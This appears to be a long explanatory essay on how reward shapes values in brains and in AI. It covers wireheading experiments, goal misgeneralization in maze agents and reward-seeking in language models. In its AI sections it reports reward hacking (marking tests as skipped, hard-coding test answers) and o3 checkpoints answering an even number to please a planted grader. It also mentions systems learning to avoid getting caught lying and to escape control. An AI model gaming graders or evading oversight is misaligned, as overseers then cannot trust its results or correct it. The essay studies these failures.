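Rong and Kleiman-Weiner give learning a large role partly because cultures differ so much in what their members enjoy and admire. People in some places find spicy food painful, while people elsewhere find food bland without spice. Parents also differ in whether they encourage curiosity. Evolution could not have prepared people for every local custom. A child who adopts her elders' goals also doesn't have to work out for herself which goals will serve her in the long run.

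In a stronger version of the cultural argument, children absorb kindness as they absorb the grammar of their language, by living among people who take it for granted. Reward may then have little to do with it. Byrnes replies that people imitate one another because they want to. A child who sees someone take an apple from a cupboard may do the same because he already wanted an apple. A teenager may take up skateboarding because he admires skateboarders, which gives him a new desire to skate. Byrnes adds that the idea of being unkind occurs to people in every culture, so they must have some motive for choosing kindness.

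His reply supports a role for innate social rewards but leaves the content of many values to culture. A drive for approval gives people a reason to wear whatever their friends admire, whether or not that is jeans. The same drive could make someone proud of honesty in one group and of successful cheating in another.

Sznycer and colleagues argue that culture would be an unreliable guide to kinship. A mother is equally related to all her children, but her son may have a full brother and a half-sister, and on average he shares twice as much recent ancestry with the brother. Evolutionary theory predicts that she will urge him to treat them alike, while selection favours his helping the brother more. He therefore can't rely on her teaching to learn how closely he is related to each. This is a good reason for people to have evolved to use cues that don't depend on teaching. They may still take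 account of what their families tell them, as Lieberman and colleagues' results for altruism suggest.

### Could engineers reward an AI system's thoughts?

Byrnes hopes that studying social instincts can lead to better reward functions for AI. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), he complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably spend only a few paragraphs on what the reward function should be. Yet reversing the reward in a program that learns the board game Reversi would make it expert at losing instead of winning. He wants researchers to look for a reward function that would make a powerful AI system care about people's welfare, or to show that none exists.

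Most reward functions in AI depend only on behaviour and its visible results, and Byrnes calls these "behaviorist". If a designer penalises a system for lying, the penalty applies only when the reward function detects the lie. The system could learn to avoid lying or to avoid getting caught. Once it benefits from an undetected lie, training favours learning to avoid getting caught. Byrnes expects a capable system of this kind to act cooperatively while looking for chances to escape human control.

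Sympathy works differently in Byrnes's account, because the thought of a victim can be unpleasant even if nobody discovers the harm. He suggests that engineers look for rewards that similarly depend on what an AI system is thinking. This would require a way to interpret the activity inside its network, as the short-term predictors crudely do in the brain. He has no finished design and presents his ideas as a starting point.

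One difficulty is that a learner might change its thoughts to avoid the penalty. In the discussion of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, a reader argues that a learner would keep the concepts that make it notice other people's pain because they are useful for other purposes. For example, a computer-security expert might need her specialist knowledge to realise that someone is about to suffer, but that knowledge also pays for her house. This gives the learner a reason to keep the concepts, but no reason to keep representing them in a form that the reward function can detect.

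Human social rewards also have drawbacks as a model for AI. The circuit Byrnes proposes for compassion produces spite toward anyone who counts as an enemy, so engineers would have to change it or control who counts as a friend. He acknowledges that the desire for approval can encourage both honesty and deception. Pride in being honest applies to what a person is doing now, but wanting to impress a friend tomorrow is an ordinary goal, and deception may be the easiest way to achieve it. Rewards that spread to similar thoughts also tend to produce what he calls a "diffuse soup" of goals, which may be hard for a designer to predict.

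Commenters on Byrnes's two essays about reward design raised further doubts. Byrnes contrasts the short time people need to learn to drive with the years and billions of dollars that companies have spent on self-driving cars. One commenter replied that human drivers benefit from years of earlier experience and from roads built for people, so the comparison reveals little about rewards. This is a fair criticism of the example, but it concerns how quickly people learn, while Byrnes mainly asks what they come to care about. Another commenter argued that his question already applies to language models, whose developers produce rewards by having a second model interpret written principles. This commenter thought such training mainly selects behaviour and only weakly specifies the model's goals. A third warned that working out the brain's methods in detail could also make AI systems more capable.

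Another suggestion in the comments is to build a system that treats reward as uncertain evidence of what is valuable, as people do in de Font-Reaulx's account. Such a system would have a reason to avoid irreversible actions, since it might later learn that it had been wrong. A further suggestion is to write a reward function under which the system stays useful but has no reason to resist being shut down. The commenter who favours this concedes that the evidence for it comes mainly from toy models. The proposal also requires the system to maximise its reward, and Byrnes worries that a system whose goals match its reward function too closely will exploit every error in it.

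## Do animals and people pursue the reward signal itself?

The most direct way to exploit a reward function is wireheading, which means triggering the reward signal without doing what normally causes it. People can't usually do this to their own brains, but electrodes, lasers and addictive drugs come close. Experiments with all three show how animals and people behave when they can trigger something like the signal.

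### Rats with a pedal

Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported that rats would work with no reward other than an electric current in certain parts of their brains. Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, reviewed the experiments that followed. A rat stood in a small box with a pedal that sent current through an electrode in its brain for up to half a second. When the pedal produced no reward, rats pressed it about 25 times in the first hour and at most about five times an hour after that. When the current was rewarding, they pressed at least 200 times in the first hour, and rats with electrodes in the best places pressed up to 7,000 times an hour. One rat pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

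This effect depended on the electrode's location. Rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus kept pressing the pedal for as long as they physically could, but those with electrodes further forward seemed to have had enough after a while. One of these rats pressed 1,000 times a day whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24.

To test whether the small box simply made rats press compulsively, Olds and his colleagues put the pedal at the end of a maze. The rats' first run of the day took more than 100 seconds on average on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days. Before each of those later runs, the rats had received no current since the previous day, so they must have remembered where to find it. In another test, a rat could stimulate itself three times at one pedal and then had to cross an electrified grid to reach the next. Well-fed rats endured more painful shocks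 to reach the pedal than rats that had gone 24 hours without food endured to reach a meal.

Routtenberg and Lindy (1965), in *Effects of the availability of rewarding septal and hypothalamic stimulation*, let hungry rats choose between pressing for food and pressing for electrical brain stimulation. Food was available only during a short daily session, and some rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus spent so much of that session pressing for stimulation that they starved. A rat probably can't foresee that skipping today's meal will kill it, so the choice it faced was between immediate stimulation and immediate food. The result may therefore be weaker evidence for the power of pleasure than it is often taken to be.

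These rats pursued the pedal, but that doesn't prove they were aiming at the signal, because reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it, in this case pressing. *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra* (Rossi, Sukharnikova et al., 2013) provides better evidence. Mice pressed a lever for laser stimulation of dopamine neurons, and they adjusted their rate of pressing when the researchers changed the number of presses each stimulation required. They seemed to be regulating how much stimulation they got, which a fixed habit of pressing would not achieve. Unlike pressing for food, their pressing did not decline as they got more stimulation.

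### Mice that pressed despite shocks

Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015), in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction*, studied whether mice would keep stimulating their dopamine neurons when it hurt. For 12 days, mice could press a lever to turn on a laser that stimulated these neurons, up to 80 times per session, and all of them learned to do so. An injection of cocaine beforehand cut the number of stimulations from about 85 to as few as 30 in 45 minutes, which suggests that the drug and the laser act on the same circuits.

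The researchers then paired every third stimulation with a mild electric shock to the feet, and a warning cue came before each shock. They ran the same test on mice that had learned to press for cocaine or sugar. They counted a mouse as persisting if its intake fell by less than 20%.

| What the lever delivered | Mice tested | Mice that persisted |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation of dopamine neurons | 34 | 23 (68%) |
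| Cocaine | 22 | 5 (23%) |
| Sugar water | 13 | 0 |

Pascoli and colleagues had chosen a shock strong enough to stop mice pressing for sugar, so the zero for sugar is less informative than the difference between cocaine and the laser. They suggest that direct stimulation may be more addictive than any drug, perhaps because cocaine also affects other chemicals in the brain.

The prediction-error formula suggests another reason. The laser imitates the error, δ, rather than the reward, r. An ordinary reward produces less error as the animal comes to expect it. If a laser forced the error to 1 every time and the learning rate were 0.5, the lever's value would rise to 0.5, then 1, then 1.5, with no upper limit. A real brain must have limits, but artificial dopamine could still make a lever more attractive than any food.

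Medical Xpress' *Drugs of abuse* (2018) describes a follow-up study in which 60% of mice persisted and 40% soon stopped, although all were genetically identical. The mice that persisted had stronger activity in a pathway from the orbitofrontal cortex, a decision-making area above the eyes, to the dorsal striatum. When the researchers increased this activity in a mouse that had stopped, it began to press compulsively. When they reduced the activity in a compulsive mouse, it stopped.

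In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found lower rates of persistence: 6 of 20 mice (30%) in one group and 12 of 24 (50%) in another. Mice that persisted would not work harder for a single stimulation than mice that stopped, and they were no less sensitive to pain from heat. But suppressing the superior colliculus, which helps mice detect threats such as a swooping bird, raised the number that persisted in the first group to 16. Stimulating it in the second group lowered the number to 7. The mice that gave up apparently wanted the laser about as much as the others did, but the shock affected their behavior more.

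### Patients with electrodes

A few people have also been able to stimulate their own brains. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy, Jarden and colleagues, 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, but it also produced erotic sensations. At her worst, she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and personal hygiene. She developed a chronic sore on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she tampered with the device to make the current stronger. Sometimes she begged others to limit her access to it, but each time she soon demanded it back. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes the case report at length.

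The psychiatrist Robert Heath had reported two earlier cases in the 1960s, one of them a man with narcolepsy who carried a stimulator with several buttons for 17 weeks. According to HedWeb's *Toward a Psychocivilized Society*, he said his favourite button made him feel "good", as if he were building up to an orgasm, but he could never reach one and often felt impatient and anxious. Heath's *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man* concludes that patients will stimulate some brain regions very often for reasons other than pleasure.

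Moan and Heath (1972), in *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male*, reported that a 24-year-old man with epilepsy and suicidal depression felt pleasure, euphoria and confidence during brain stimulation. They used these feelings to try to change his sexual orientation, and the study is now notorious. Mind Hacks also mentions a man with Parkinson's disease who grew fond of the morphine-like sensation of switching his implant on and off.

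These cases can't show how most people would react. All the patients were ill, and doctors are more likely to publish a case in which something remarkable happens. The electrodes were in different places, and it isn't clear that any of them reproduced the brain's normal reward signal. But the cases do show that a person can stimulate her brain compulsively while wanting someone to stop her.

### Wanting without liking

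Kent Berridge's distinction between wanting and liking, which Dayan applied to sweeteners, helps explain this. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* attributes liking to a network of small, easily disrupted "hotspots" and wanting to the much larger dopamine system. If so, a current or drug that acts mainly on dopamine could make someone pursue it intensely without getting much pleasure from it.

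Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, use this distinction to explain addiction. They argue that in susceptible people, drugs make the dopamine system more sensitive for a long time, so that people want the drug more without liking it more, and may even like it less. *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* explains that on this theory, a person can come to dislike a drug and have good reasons to avoid it, yet still crave it when she sees something she associates with it.

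A rat's rate of pressing therefore shows how much it wants the current, but not whether the rat enjoys it. People can also want something they don't endorse. The current had probably become one of the learned values of Portenoy and colleagues' patient, but she probably wouldn't have named it among her deepest values, since she asked for help to resist it.

The theory is more controversial for opioids such as heroin than for stimulants such as cocaine. Some researchers argue that people can take opioids without the dopamine system playing the role the theory assigns it. Robinson and Berridge (2026), in *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?*, reply that the theory does apply to opioids. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* argues that the theory explains why motivation increases but not why the processes that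 normally restrain it fail. The mouse experiments support this criticism, because mice with equal motivation for the laser reacted very differently to the shock.

### Most drug users do not become dependent

Medical Xpress cites clinical estimates that about one in five drug users goes from controlled to compulsive use. Pascoli and colleagues also give about 20% for cocaine, but their sources include surveys from the 1990s, when people used different drugs in different circumstances. Yang and colleagues give 20 to 50%. The estimates probably vary partly because researchers define compulsive use differently and count different groups of users.

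It is tempting to conclude that four people in five have values strong enough to resist the drug. But about three-quarters of the mice in the cocaine experiment also stopped, and presumably none of them had views about the kind of mouse they wanted to be. A shock was enough. (The comparison is loose, because pressing despite a few days of shocks is not the same as being dependent on a drug.)

People who try a drug also differ from laboratory mice in ways that could push the figure up or down. A mouse has a lever within reach and little else to do, while a person may have to find a dealer and pay, and has a job, friends and other pleasures that compete with the drug. Unlike a mouse, a person can also foresee consequences that are years away. On the other hand, the figure leaves out everyone who refused to try the drug, whose values may have protected them most. Because the figure describes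 one group of people under particular conditions, we can't use it to estimate how many would give in if the signal were free, safe and always available.

### Do existing values protect themselves?

Suppose someone offers heroin to a father who wants to see his daughter grow up. He expects it to feel wonderful, but he also expects that in a few months he would want heroin more than he wanted to read to her at bedtime. He refuses because he judges that future by what he wants now, which is to be there for his daughter. The amount of reward he would get in that future affects his decision only as a warning. Shard theory also predicts this refusal, since a shard makes a person less likely to choose plans that would weaken it.

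A reply in the online discussion *What's the Relationship Between "Human Values" and the Brain's Reward System?* goes further, arguing that the brain slowly prunes unused circuits, so circuits last longer if they influence a person's decisions in ways that keep those circuits in use. On this view, a person's values began as strategies for getting reward. If she found a far better source of reward, the old strategies would go unused and could be pruned, so the values that survive are those that steer her away from such discoveries. Another participant called the idea of self-preserving circuits a strong claim. The argument about the father doesn't depend on it, because he only has to foresee how he would change and care about the result.

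A participant in the same discussion raises an objection that also applied to Byrnes's example of people who refuse an addictive drug. The father might be protecting his future rewards rather than his love for his daughter. The two explanations predict different responses to a perfectly safe implant that would give him intense reward for the rest of his life, while other people looked after his health and his daughter. He should accept it if he is only maximising reward, but still refuse if he cares about being her father. Nobody has made a real offer of this kind, and his answer to a hypothetical one might not match what he would do.

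A simpler explanation is that people avoid wireheading because they have never had access to the signal. A reward can only strengthen what someone has done. Nobody craves an electrode she has never used, just as the rats had no interest in the pedal until it delivered current. This explains well why people don't crave the signal before exposure, but not why people who could get heroin turn it down. They might refuse because they fear prison, an overdose or their friends' disapproval, none of which requires them to care about how their values would change. The evidence from before exposure is therefore compatible with the idea that people avoid wireheading to protect their values, but does little to confirm it.

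After exposure, lack of access can no longer protect anyone. If it had been the only protection, every person and animal that gained access should have kept seeking the reward despite any harm. The starving rats and the woman with the thalamic electrode fit this prediction, but most drug users and a large minority of the mice in the laser experiments do not. Even so, repeated exposure seems to weaken the father's kind of protection. He can reject heroin today because he judges it by what he wants now, but months of use would change the wants he judges it by.

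People can still reject the signal on reflection. De Font-Reaulx points out that we regard compulsively pressing a button for reward as pathological, which would be strange if the signal were what we ultimately wanted. He compares manufactured reward to an optical illusion, which we can discount once we know its cause. The comparison may fit better than he intends, because in a familiar illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after we have measured them. Portenoy and colleagues' patient likewise knew that the sensation came from her electrode but still wanted it. She could act on her better judgement only by having someone else keep the device, and that might have worked if she had been unable to get it back.

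## What do reinforcement-learning agents end up pursuing?

Researchers can retrain an artificial agent with different rewards as often as they like to see which goals result, which nobody can do with a child's upbringing. They write the reward function themselves, and they can put the trained agent in situations where different goals would lead to different behavior.

Alex Turner thinks that training large neural networks with reward will not make reward their main goal, although they may come to value it weakly. In his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, he argues that the usual textbook description of reinforcement-learning agents as learning to maximise reward misleads people about what a trained agent wants. He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without getting reward. A cleaning robot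 of this kind would press its own reward button and leave the rubbish on the floor.

### How a reward changes a policy

Turner's argument is clearest for policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly so that rewarded actions become more likely. Suppose an agent in a video game must go left or right, and scores the option of going right as

θ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

- x₁ is 1 if there is a coin on the right and −1 if it is on the left.
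- x₂ is 2 because the wall at the end of the level is on the right, and is large and easy to see.
- w₁ and w₂ are connection strengths, which both start at zero.

The probability of going right is p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), which is 0.5 at first. When the agent goes right and receives a reward r, the simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes each strength by

Δwᵢ = αr(1 − p)xᵢ

In training, the coin is always beside the wall and gives a reward of 1. With a learning rate α of 1, the first coin raises w₁ to 0.5 and w₂ to 1. The score rises to 2.5, and the agent now goes right 92% of the time. If the coin is then on the left, the score is −0.5 + 2 = 1.5, so the agent goes right, away from the coin, 82% of the time. The reward function correctly rewarded only coins, but the update strengthened the agent's response to everything it could see, and the wall was easier to see than the coin.

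The reward r appears in this calculation only as a multiplier in the update. The agent doesn't receive r as an input, so it can't base a decision on r.

Turner gives the example of a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot's network was computing at the time, which was probably about rubbish and bins. Suppose the robot later works out what the button does. Pressing it would turn the robot into one that presses buttons instead of clearing up rubbish. A robot that wants clean floors therefore has a reason to leave the button alone, much as a father who wants to see his daughter grow up has a reason to refuse heroin.

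Mathematicians have proved that some learning algorithms eventually find the policy with the most reward if the agent explores thoroughly. These proofs don't settle what real agents end up pursuing, because a person who explored that thoroughly would have tried every addictive drug, and a robot would soon destroy itself.

Another argument is that training selects for high reward and so must produce agents that want it. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive success without producing animals that pursue it as such. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it, such as reaching the only red object in a room.

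This reply is weaker when the reward function contains errors. One critic pointed out that a system trained on human ratings can almost always earn slightly more reward by working out what the rater will reward. Steven Byrnes answered that a slight advantage in reward need not determine which policy the system learns, because learning algorithms favour some policies for other reasons. An agent that can foresee how training would change it might also avoid situations in which the reward doesn't match the task.

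### What Turner later changed

In September 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to "model-free" policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy without learning to predict what its actions will lead to. This is a large concession, because people often plan by predicting the results of their actions. He had already corrected the essay's original claim that reward strengthens the computations that came before it, and now says only that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain kinds of situation.

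Turner restated his position in December 2025, after many people had asked him whether reward hacking by language models had proved him wrong. He distinguished trying to raise the reward signal for its own sake from gaming a specification, as when a program hard-codes the expected test answers instead of computing them. He argued that nearly all observed reward hacking is specification gaming. He still held that the definition of reward does not make it the agent's goal, that reward functions in practice do not represent goals, and that trained systems will not mainly pursue the reward signal.

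But he was less certain of the last of these claims than he had been in 2022. He withdrew his earlier argument that an agent would form other goals before it had any concept of reward, because language models have already been trained on text about reward when their reinforcement learning begins. He also said his prediction would be refuted if a system produced by standard training chose a higher reward signal over a finished task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and also tried to influence the signal itself.

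### Agents that do optimise reward

An agent that plans by predicting reward does seem to optimise it. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go, searches through possible continuations and favours the moves it estimates are most likely to win, and its reward function rewards winning. Turner also accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined to maximise reward, would take control of its reward signal, but he doubts that real training leads to anything like it.

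However, AlphaZero plans only about the board. It has no representation of the computer that stores its score, so it can pursue what the reward function measures without pursuing the reward signal itself. A planner also relies on learned estimates, which can be as wrong as the coin agent's policy. The objection shows that reward can be an agent's target, but not which planners would press the button.

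The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that Turner's thesis fails even when restricted to model-free methods, because a simple learning rule can produce a network that plans. Suppose REINFORCE trains a network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A network with no inputs learns to choose left. If the levers are then swapped, it keeps choosing left until further training slowly changes it. Now suppose the network has a memory, receives its reward history as an input, and has trained on levers that occasionally swap. After a swap, it chooses the wrong lever a few times and then switches, with no further change to its connections.

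REINFORCE contains no model of the levers, but it has produced a network that behaves as if it had one and were using it to calculate the probability of a swap. For illustration, suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and there is a 1% chance that they have just swapped. Each failure on the previously good lever is four times as likely if they have. After three failures in a row, the probability of a swap is 39%, and after four it is 72%, so the network should then switch levers.

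Gwern's example shows that model-free training does not always produce agents indifferent to reward. Unlike the coin agent, the network in this example receives reward as an input, so it will follow the rewards wherever they go. It has no action, however, that would let it tamper with the mechanism that produces them.

Another objection is that researchers keep the learning methods that produce high reward and abandon those that don't, so the whole process selects for reward even if a single update is not aimed at it. The commenter who raised this objection added that researchers also want efficient methods that work on many tasks. He predicted that Dreamer, a method that learns a model of its environment, would produce agents closer to true reward maximisers than the simpler methods used in the best-known experiments. Turner thought selection by researchers was probably too weak to make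 agents care about reward.

*Physics of RL*, an essay from March 2026, models mathematically when training would favour agents that reason about how they will be graded. An agent can succeed at each task either through this reasoning or through a skill specific to that task. When an approach succeeds, it becomes more common, and practice makes it more effective. With only one task, the specific skill may catch up before reasoning about grading has spread. But reasoning about grading can transfer between tasks, so it gains more from varied training. In the simulations, it could win even if it was very rare at first, as long as training was varied enough.

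The result depends on the assumption that reasoning about grading gives an advantage on average and transfers at least as well as specific skills do. The essay concedes that some of its other assumptions are unrealistic, including the assumption that practising a specific skill doesn't help an agent that reasons about grading. In the discussion, Byrnes objected that the model conflates planning ahead with treating the grading process as something the agent could change, though an agent could do either without the other.

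The strategies an agent happens to try early on also matter. Suppose it uses strategy A 30% of the time and strategy B 10% of the time, both always succeed, and everything else fails. Its average reward is 0.4. Under REINFORCE, a strategy's score rises on average by its frequency times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so A gains 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and B gains 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. A's lead grows, although B earns the same reward. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the AI safety research group Geodesic, calls this a rich-get-richer effect. If A involves thinking about the task and B involves thinking about the grader, the reward does not determine which the agent ends up doing.

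Defining "optimisation target" clearly resolves some of the dispute. A learning algorithm can push a policy towards higher reward without the policy representing reward. Olli Järviniemi reviewed *Reward is not the optimization target* favourably, retracted his review and later reinstated it. He thinks reward-seeking behaviour is very likely, but agrees with Turner that it is "not tautologically true" that a trained agent will optimise reward. Even the critics' examples support this modest claim, because whether reward becomes the target depends on an agent's inputs, memory and training.

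### Coins, cheese and keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of agents that competently pursue the wrong goal even though the reward function is correct. In the game CoinRun, an agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

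Counting coins alone can hide this failure, because an agent often runs into the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

More varied training helped considerably. Langosco and colleagues greatly improved the agent's behaviour by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough. The policy-gradient formula may explain why a few exceptions can have a large effect. For a rewarded move to the left, −p replaces 1 − p in the formula, so an unlikely success changes the weights a lot. If the agent in the worked example went left and found a coin there, w₁ would jump from 0.5 to 1.32 and w₂ would fall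 from 1 to −0.64.

An agent can act against its own value estimates. The CoinRun agent's value estimates were highest beside the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, an agent pursuing high estimated value should have stayed beside it. The CoinRun agent ran straight through in all 114 trials in which it reached the wall.

In another game, an agent got a reward for opening chests, each of which used up a key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When keys were plentiful, the agent still went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chest. Sometimes it even tried to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory display. The agent had apparently come to pursue keys, originally a means to reward, even when they were no longer useful.

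Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner of a maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, including Turner, examined this agent's network in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They tested the agent in about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. Its choice varied, and three measurements of distance predicted it 82.4% of the time, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The agent was more likely to go to cheese that was close in a straight line, even after the researchers controlled for path length. This resembles shard theory's picture of goals that particular situations activate.

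The team found 11 channels in the network that tracked the cheese's position. They could often send the agent to a different part of the maze by raising a single number in one of these channels, out of 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network. The agent therefore had an internal representation of one of its goals.

What an agent learns can also depend on chance. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests that colour mattered more than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version of the maze. They concluded that the agents detected the goal through one colour channel of the image, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Changing only the random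 seed, the number that sets the random choices in training, could change an agent's preference.

### Predicting goals from a training history

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) tried to use the goals an agent has trained on to predict what it will pursue. Their agents moved around small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching the object and −0.1 for every other step. Each stage of training lasted three million steps and had one goal.

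Three colours and four shapes gave 12 possible goals, so the researchers trained 12 agents, one for each goal. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, which added 96 more. These 108 agents saw only their goal objects in training. Another 190 agents trained with an unrewarded distractor object in at least some of their mazes, for a total of 298.

After training, Brown and Young placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 24 objects, some in a new colour or one of two new shapes, and tested each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times. Training had not required the agents to choose consistently between such objects, so an agent might have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses.

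To test for consistency, the researchers gave each object a score like a chess rating, so that the difference between two scores predicted how often an agent would choose one object over the other. They calculated the scores from three-quarters of an agent's choices and used them to predict the rest. Excluding near-ties, the scores predicted the preferred object 89.73% of the time across all 298 agents. The agents' preferences were therefore fairly coherent, even among objects they had never seen.

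Among the 12 agents trained on a single goal without distractors, shape usually counted for more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on a red cross mainly pursued crosses, but one trained on a red diamond mainly pursued red things. In the yellow-gem experiment, colour had counted for more overall, so neither pattern seems to be a general law.

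Early preferences also persisted. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue objects and diamonds. It met neither in the second stage, so it could not learn that they no longer brought reward. A monkey's estimate for a barren tree, by contrast, fades because the monkey keeps visiting the tree and finding nothing.

Existing preferences could also block new ones. An agent trained first on a red diamond and then on a red cross came to value red even more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross did. Rats show the same blocking effect with cues for sugar.

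### Why the order of training matters

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call latent policy gradients. It replaces an agent's 4.8 million network parameters with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, and simulates how training would change them. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. The probability that the agent goes to the object rather than reaching nothing is

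p = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ)

Training raises the goal's value in steps proportional to

(1 − τv)p(1 − p)

where τ (tau) sets how far training goes. The steps shrink to zero when v reaches 1/τ. The researchers' best fit was τ = 0.698, so training stops when the goal's value is about 1.43.

The colour and shape share the increase according to how strongly each feature influences learning. If training has time to finish, and if learning about one feature does not spill over to others, each gains

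(1.43 − v) × k/(k_colour + k_shape)

where v is the goal's value at the start of the stage and k is the feature's strength. The fitted strengths are about 4.5 for red, 8.9 for crosses and 3.5 for diamonds.

Suppose an agent starts with every value at zero and trains on a red diamond. Red gains 1.43 × 4.5/8 = 0.80, and diamonds gain 0.63. The agent then trains on a red cross, which already has a value of 0.80 because it is red. Only 0.63 remains to be learned, of which crosses get 0.42 and red gets 0.21. If the agent trains on the red cross first, crosses get their share of the full 1.43.

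| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.01 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.01 | 0.42 | 0.95 |

If both two-stage agents are offered a blue cross and a blue diamond, the model predicts that the agent that started with the diamond will choose it 55% of the time, while the agent that started with the cross will choose the cross 63% of the time. Including the fitted starting values and the spillovers between features raises these figures to 61% and 73%. The two agents prefer different shapes even though they trained on the same goals for the same number of steps.

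If the two goals shared no feature, whichever came second would start with a value of zero, so order would make no difference in this simplified version. This matches the experiments, where order had strong effects only when the goals shared a feature.

Brown and Young compared the full model with simpler ones by measuring how far each one's predictions were from the agents' actual choices:

| Prediction method | Average error (KL divergence) |
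|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.151 |
| Same model, ignoring the order of the stages | 0.153 |
| Same model, using only the last stage | 0.204 |
| Treating every outcome as equally likely | 0.368 |

An agent's earlier training clearly matters, because the model that leaves it out does much worse. But leaving out the order of the training stages makes little difference across the whole set of agents. Order affected accuracy more when the researchers fitted the models to agents with one stage of training and then predicted the choices of agents with two. The error was then 0.185 for the full model and 0.202 for the model without order.

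### Can these agents stand in for brains or language models?

The similarity to brains is closest for simple learning. Brown and Young based their model partly on the Rescorla–Wagner model of conditioning, which also predicts blocking. Any learner that stops changing once its predictions or actions are good enough might show blocking, so the similarity doesn't mean that brains use policy gradients. Brains also have innate detectors, memories and several kinds of training signal, all of which the maze agents lack.

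Language models likewise go through several stages of training, and the maze experiments give a reason to expect early stages to influence what a model learns in later ones. But the maze agents started from random connections, whereas a language model has learned from a huge amount of text before it receives any reward. The preference for shape probably reflects the type of image-processing network. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one learning algorithm and at most two stages of training. They also trained each agent with only one random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that the seed alone can change a preference. The large number of related agents partly makes up for this.

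These experiments can't show whether an agent that understands its reward would pursue it. Each maze agent saw only the current image, with no record of its past rewards and no way to affect how the program calculated them. It could learn to pursue crosses or the colour red, but it could not choose the reward signal over either.

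## Do language models learn to pursue reward?

Unlike the maze agents, a language model has trained on text about graders and software tests before its reinforcement learning begins, so it can often work out how its answer will score. A grader is the program, model or person that scores an AI system's output. For a coding task, the grader is usually a set of tests that run the code and check the results.

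Many language models also write out their reasoning before they answer. This gives researchers some evidence about a model's aims that they could not get from a maze agent, but the evidence is incomplete.

### Hacking a test, thinking about the grader and seeking reward

A model that has to fix a program might pass the tests by marking the hard ones so that the testing software skips them. This is reward hacking, but it reveals little about what the model is aiming for. Training may just have strengthened a habit of marking tests this way, as it strengthened the CoinRun agent's habit of running to the right.

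A reward-seeking model chooses its actions based on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model that reasons at length about what the grader is checking, but then ignores its conclusions and does what the user asked, is not reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model will work honestly if it expects the grader to reward honest work.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for reward-seeking in checkpoints of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 (copies saved partway through training). Their companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), describes a checkpoint that had to produce a random odd number. The prompt also contained a stray block of data about a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

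The researchers picked that example because it was striking, but the behaviour was not rare. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of attempts and acted to satisfy it in 39 to 42%. In some attempts, then, they must have acted to satisfy the grader without writing about it.

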